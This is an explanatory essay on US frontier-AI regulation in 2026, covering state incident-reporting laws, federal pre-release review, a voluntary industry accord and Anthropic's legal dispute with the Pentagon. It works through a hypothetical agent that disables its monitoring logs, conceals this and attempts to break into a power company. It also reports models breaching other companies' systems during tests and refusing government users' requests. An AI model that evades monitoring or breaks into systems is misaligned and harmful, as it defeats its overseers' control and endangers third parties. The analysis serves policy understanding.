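In California, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just big enough to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them. In Illinois, large developers face civil penalties for similar failures and for skipping the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

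### A serious incident in January 2027

Suppose a large developer, Halyard, sells access to its models throughout the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers discover that an AI agent working on Halyard's own code has been switching off the logs they use to monitor it and hiding the fact. While the logs were off, the agent tried to break into a power company's network.

Halyard first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". All three laws recognise four kinds:

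- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

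Halyard's lawyers conclude that the agent's deception fits the last of these. They could have decided that the break-in attempt was too weak to raise the risk of catastrophe, and Halyard would then have reported nothing. California partly guards against this by barring developers from punishing employees who work on such risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about well-founded concerns over a violation or a catastrophic danger.

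If foreign spies had merely copied Halyard's weights, these laws would not have required the company to report the theft until someone was hurt or the damage became catastrophic. This gap is strange, given that much of the government's interest in these companies concerns national security.

New York's reporting period begins when Halyard has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Halyard has those facts on Monday morning, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January. Under the engrossed bill, Halyard must also notify the Illinois agency and attorney general by then. California's deadline is Tuesday 26 January, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the reporting portal. If Halyard discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because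 the power company supplies a hospital, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

None of the recipients can use these laws to make Halyard switch off the agent or withdraw a model. California's Office of Emergency Services can review the report and send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York's office can share it with other government bodies, and Illinois officials have similar powers. The attorneys general of California and New York can seek penalties if Halyard reports late, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but an incident is not in itself a violation. Any stronger action would have to rely on other laws, which these statutes leave intact.

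The report may therefore matter most to the Commerce Department, although Halyard did not send it there and none of the three laws requires it to. If an official in Sacramento chooses to forward the report, Commerce could respond with an is-informed letter about the model. In June 2026 the federal government acted within days of a tip, while California ordinarily gives developers 15 days just to file a report.

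The public would probably learn very little, because the laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymous, combined information once a year, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Halyard's incident would come too late for that first report.

### Federal attempts to override the states

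In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026), and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

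Congress can override a state law (pre-emption), and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but an executive order can't repeal one. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York may also accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal scheme in place of those due under their own laws, although New York would still require copies.

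The most detailed federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On 9 July the Congressional Research Service still described it as a draft and also listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would make developers evaluate certain models before deploying them.

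The Obernolte-Trahan draft would move much of the state system to the federal level. Developers with over $50 million in revenue would report incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or to the police within 24 hours if lives were at risk. The theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a month's delay could lead to $30 million in fines. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and bring cases themselves.

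Large developers would also need an audit every six months from an organisation that the Center licenses. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these auditors would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the draft, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Center could demand extra audits, but it couldn't order a developer to hold back a model.

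The draft requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and it lets attorneys general seek injunctions as well as fines. If a developer's framework ruled out releasing a model above some level of risk, a court might be able to block the release. This would give the state control over a launch, but only where the company had written the limit itself.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate what happens after a model is deployed. It is unclear how much of SB 53 would survive. The report that accompanies a release probably would, but a framework covers both development and deployment, and the summaries of internal use are hard to classify as either. The federal duties and the bar on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

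## Voluntary review before release, and informal pressure

No US law in force requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. But in June 2026 OpenAI withheld its newest models from the public for 13 days because the White House had asked it to. Officials and OpenAI both called the delay voluntary. Whether it was voluntary depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and possibly nobody had decided that.

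### When a request is voluntary

Officials apply informal pressure when they try to change a company's decision without using a legal power to order the change. They may ask politely, criticise the company in public, or mention a contract that is up for renewal. A company that goes along is acting voluntarily if refusing would leave it no worse off than if the officials had never asked. Suppose a ministry offers to test a new model for free. A developer that declines loses only the free test. If the ministry adds that export licences have been slow lately, the developer may reasonably conclude that declining will slow its own licences, leaving it worse off than if the ministry had never made the offer.

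This test is hard to apply to officials who have a lot of power over a company, because the company may not feel free to refuse anything they ask, even when they sincerely mean it as a request.

US constitutional law lets officials persuade but not coerce, at least where speech is concerned. The leading recent case is National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office. After a school shooting in 2018, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told the insurer Lloyd's in private that she would overlook other infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment's free-speech protections.

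Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. An official with direct power over a company can coerce it with fairly mild language.

Vullo would help an AI developer less than it helped the NRA. The rule protects speech, and no court has settled whether launching a model is speech. An official worried about hacking is also not obviously trying to suppress anyone's views. Customers who lose access to a model would also have to show that official pressure caused the loss. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month after Vullo, the Court turned away social media users who blamed officials for the removal of posts, because they couldn't show that the platforms had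 acted under official pressure rather than on their own judgement. A plaintiff who wins may still not get much. In 2025 an appeals court held that Maria Vullo, the official the NRA had sued, did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Executive Order 14409

Developers were already giving the US government models to test before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give access to major new models, before and after release, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. They also gave officials no obvious say over a launch.

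The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to design something more systematic. It has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
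2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to secure important systems.

A developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, because the test is secret and officials share the results only "as appropriate". The test also measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

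The order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead described a review of up to a month before public release.

The order puts no limit on how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days, the partners can have it from 31 March, but the order gives no date for anyone else. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the developer and the government might never release a model broadly. An earlier draft had asked for the government to have 90 days rather than 30, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation,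 according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but the order does not ban one. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's export controls, which Commerce used ten days later to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

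### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the forthcoming GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this account to an unnamed source. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

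On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to those partners only. How much say officials had in choosing them is unclear. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. That feedback could have been a veto or just a few comments.

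The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, and it did. A White House official denied that the administration had given approval, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

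The official was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But the request clearly affected what OpenAI did, since Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch and was limiting it because the government had asked. Because OpenAI agreed, it is less clear whether the government could have imposed the decision.

OpenAI said it disliked this kind of process and didn't want it to become the default, but thought that agreeing was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This could mean that OpenAI feared a longer delay if it refused, or that it wanted officials on its side while they were still writing the rules. In the same announcement, OpenAI also argued that test scores can't capture every way people might misuse a model, so it was adding safeguards and releasing the model in phases. This argument is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement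 about the open launch, unless OpenAI gave it more weight after the White House called.

Other evidence also suggests that fear of the Commerce Department wasn't the whole explanation. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took down its models. The Information noted that Anthropic had itself given Mythos only to selected partners in April. Developers sometimes limit a launch for their own reasons, so a limited launch doesn't by itself prove pressure.

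If OpenAI had sued, a judge applying the Vullo factors would have had mixed evidence. The known wording was a request, and none of these accounts mentions a threat. But Lutnick took part, and he had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened, and that silence would probably have lost it the case, though a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next launch has a strong reason to stay silent.

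### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

The government remained interested in partner lists after the limited launch ended in July. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company had run its own early-access programme, Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and adds the White House's reply that participation was voluntary.

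If CNBC's sources are right, this is a bigger change than a two-week delay. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank that wants to repair its systems and to a security company that wants to outdo its competitors. The executive order provides for the government to "collaborate" in choosing partners, not to choose them alone. But two anonymous sources are thin evidence for exactly how much of the choice the government dictated.

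On 4 August officials showed the finished or nearly finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. They did not plan to publish it, and by 13 October they still hadn't, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. What outsiders know comes mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main points:

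- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the final product as possible.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
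- During the review the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs access to it in detail, and limits its own employees' use of it.

The last point would extend the government's influence to how a company uses its own models internally, which most levers barely affect. A developer that follows it could not use its best new model for its own research while officials examined that model. But the restriction would last a month at most and would come at the end of development, when the company may already have used earlier versions for a long time. The framework has no reported effect on training.

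Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. These include the strongest Chinese models, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test even if the framework covered them. American companies that publish weights are spared the review, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval.

People across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress from the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute from the free-market right. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some details, but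 argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller ones and leaves Congress to legislate without knowing what it would be replacing.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber test itself secret, because developers could use a published test to learn how to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from it too. It is much harder to think of a security reason for hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes, or how a company can object to the result.

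### The September accord

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and by early August Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during tests. On 29 September the heads of six companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text and lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Trump.

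Each company committed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models don't break into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

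Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It has no penalties, and the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). From 2028, by contrast, Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of each audit.

Unlike the executive order, the accord mentions training, but only as something the company should monitor. It gives officials no say over what a company trains or when it launches a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making self-regulation the government's official response to the summer's failures, and the accord's terms support that reading. If anything, it moves away from the approach of June, when officials wanted to see a model before customers did.

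The commitments could still acquire some legal force indirectly. According to the text, it may make sense to turn them into "laws or regulations" over time. A developer that copies them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 must comply with them. US consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a company that advertises outside audits but never has one.

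People's reactions matched what they had wanted beforehand. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball quotes Pascal in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord.

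### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

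By mid-October the force had adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock that runs out around mid-February 2027, and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No federal statute yet requires these reports. California's law does, but the reports go to the state government. The force has asked for roughly what the Obernolte-Trahan draft would make compulsory, without the draft's deadlines or fines.

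A developer deciding whether to ignore the force would probably consider its members' powers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and Bessent's Treasury runs sanctions. Under Vullo, a stern statement is more likely to be seen as a threat when the speaker has this kind of regulatory power.

Also in October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael threatened the use of export controls. This was closer to open coercion than anything officials are known to have told OpenAI in June, because Michael named the penalty. The Defense Department doesn't issue these controls, though, so the threat depends on the Commerce Department's willingness to carry it out. Kessler's warning in July to developers tempted to skip voluntary testing suggests that Commerce might be willing.

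### Whether this is de facto licensing

De facto licensing is a state of affairs in which developers wait for government approval before release although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created such a system but that the steps together amount to one. The argument needs four premises:

1. Officials decide which models need review.
2. Developers of those models hold them back until officials are satisfied.
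3. Officials decide who may use a model in the meantime.
4. Refusing would cost a developer more than waiting.

The evidence for the first premise is good, since the NSA director sets a secret threshold. A developer can decline to submit its model for the test, but GPT-5.6 drew attention because officials thought, evidently without needing a finished test, that it had "Mythos-like" capability.

One well-documented case, GPT-5.6, supports the second premise. Forlini reported that Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July, but giving officials access is different from waiting for their approval. The White House disputes the third premise, which depends on anonymous sources and on how much "feedback" meant in June.

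The fourth premise matters most, because without it the other three describe only cooperation. Anthropic's experience partly supports it. Commerce acted over a reported jailbreak in a model already on the market, which doesn't show what would happen to a company that declined a review of a model with no known flaw. Kessler's and Michael's remarks give some indication. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over defence work may also have made other developers more cautious. But no developer is publicly known to have refused a request like the one OpenAI received, so we can only guess at the consequences of refusing.

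On this evidence, the label fits the launch of GPT-5.6 quite well. It is less accurate as a description of a settled system, because the arrangement covers a narrow class of closed models and officials have never publicly rejected one. The arrangement may work without being settled, because a developer that only suspects the fourth premise is true will act as if it were, at least while the launch it is putting at risk is worth more than two weeks of sales.

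The White House replies that participation is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. This is correct about formal authority, but it doesn't refute the critics' claim about practical leverage. The reply would be stronger if the White House could name a developer that had skipped the review of a covered model without consequences.

Just Security's essay argues instead that large developers agree because the arrangement suits them. In its account, the administration governs by controlling access to things other people need and rewarding its allies with that access. Leading developers have spent billions on AI and want protection from competitors. They get it, along with some of the government's legitimacy, if they help write the rules and choose the "trusted partners". On the day of the order, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance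 of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, which would be strange if the government were coercing it.

But OpenAI may want mandatory evaluations because it disliked the improvised ones. A published standard would bind its competitors too, and OpenAI would know in advance when it could launch. A company can also act from both self-interest and pressure. It may like the idea of review, dislike the delay, and accept both because it can't have the review without the delay.

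Critics on the right mostly object to officials' discretion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the administration is heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, complains of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Critics on the left share that complaint and worry more about favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Nobody has reported such favouritism, but it would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

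Many of these critics still want some form of review. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight placed in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Congressional Research Service says review might find vulnerabilities earlier, but warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer stays out or 30 days is too short. After a summer in which several developers' models broke into real systems, there is a fairly strong case for having someone outside the company examine a model before release, but a weaker case for letting that reviewer work without rules.

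### What a mandatory licence would require

A president can't create a licence for AI models by executive order alone. According to Just Security's essay, courts would quickly block a permit process with no plausible basis in statute, and Executive Order 14409 invokes no particular statute. Since West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court has also expected clear language from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance. The release of frontier models would surely count as such a question.

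Congress would have to define which models the licence covers, name an agency, and set the grounds for refusal, a deadline and a penalty for launching without permission. Instead of a general licence, the Center for American Progress favours a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction. The FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at parts of this. Trump opposed federal legislation as of September, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

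A statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. A rule that people need official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A developer would argue that a model, or at least its output, is speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people don't read them to learn their author's ideas. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

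The government's best reply would be that the licence regulates a model's capabilities, such as the ability to break into a power company's network, regardless of the political views in its output. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned a major speech platform unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because Congress had a national security reason unrelated to the content of the videos. A licence that let officials object to the views in a model's output would be much harder to defend in court, and this administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing.

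If judges did treat a model as speech, the procedure would matter as much as the purpose. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court promptly if it wanted to forbid a film, and to carry the burden of proof. The voluntary review has a 30-day limit on its first stage but no limit on the partner stage. It also has no route to a judge and no published standard, so no one could be asked to prove that a model had failed it.

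## Defence contracts and exclusion from them

A government that buys from a developer can demand contract terms that it would need a statute to impose on anyone else, though the developer can refuse to sign. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in early 2026. The department responded by excluding the company from defence work, and its secretary also tried to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

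### How a buyer gains power over a seller

A contract gives the buyer whatever rights the seller agrees to. If the seller won't agree, the buyer can stop buying, which hurts the seller in proportion to how much the buyer was buying. A very large buyer can also make its other suppliers choose between doing business with it and with the seller.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $100 million from the defence ministry and $3 billion from companies that also work for the ministry. If the ministry stops buying, the developer loses 1 per cent of its revenue. If the ministry also makes its contractors drop the developer, it could lose up to 31 per cent. Many contractors would comply, because replacing an AI supplier is easier than replacing the ministry's business.

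A buyer has less power when it can't easily replace the product, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and never would be again, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. He said that getting a model to work in classified systems takes much more than putting software on a public cloud.

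### The money involved

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The figure comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

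Spread over two years, the Pentagon agreement's ceiling comes to $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the agreement was worth less than 5 per cent of the revenue Anthropic expected that year. The company could afford to lose the agreement, but it had much more to lose from customers who also worked for the government.

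### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Its terms for defence users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

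These were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

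Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different argument for each restriction. He thought a promise to stay within the law was not enough to limit surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with. For example, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people that no team of analysts would have time to piece together, but a model could do it for all of them. He defended the weapons restriction on the grounds that Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to do the work safely, given the harm a mistake would cause.

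The Pentagon's main reply was that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want to make that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei had told the department before the rupture that Anthropic did not object to that use.

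### The order of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly declined on 26 February.

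At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department had six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and ordered that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

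Taken literally, Hegseth's order to boycott Anthropic would have applied to Amazon, which has large defence contracts and also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Ending a contract normally affects only the government's own use of a model, but a boycott of this kind could cut a developer off from its data centres and so stop it from training new models or serving the public. The department's lawyers later conceded that the boycott had no legal basis, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

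The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower. Anthropic told its customers that the designation applied only to their direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, not to their other business with the company. The department's chief information officer gave defence offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies had already acted on Trump's post. The Treasury, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and others removed Claude or told staff to do so. The nuclear weapons agency ordered Anthropic to stop work.

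On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation and described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two similar statutes, but Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

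| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | Defense secretary | Head of an agency |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it can exclude a supplier from | Purchases for national security systems | An agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered information technology |
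| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the exclusion, unless an urgent security interest justifies acting at once.

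On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. The department could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers.

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to move quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

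By the time of Lin's final ruling on 27 August, the Pentagon had largely abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might use a hidden way into Claude to disable or alter it during a war. Anthropic had shown, unchallenged, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon also tested each new model before using it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had publicly criticised it.

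Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with covert sabotage by hostile actors. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not acting covertly. Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered a less intrusive measure, such as using the ordinary rules for removing a contractor.

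The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech, but Lin rejected this, citing the Supreme Court's decision for the NRA in Vullo. Anthropic also had much better evidence of coercion than OpenAI would have had over GPT-5.6, because the president and the defense secretary had published their threats.

On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was probably correct, although it seemed to defy a federal judge, because Lin had ruled on section 3252 and had no power to review the designation under section 4713.

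### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Three weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The courts differed partly because of the statutes' wording. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to interfere with its function or use. The Pentagon therefore did not have to portray an American company as an adversary. But sabotage is the definition's leading example, and it is hard to see a restriction that the seller openly wrote into a contract as the same kind of act.

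Besides the contract, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. This is the best argument for the exclusion, because a customer can't overrule a refusal trained into a model the way it can ignore a contract clause.

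The argument would be stronger if the refusals had involved military work. Lin described one case from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version built for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could also have tested for unwanted refusals before installing a model.

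The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The ultimatum of 24 February supports this, since Hegseth tied the penalty to that term. And Amodei had argued for limits on AI for years without such a penalty.

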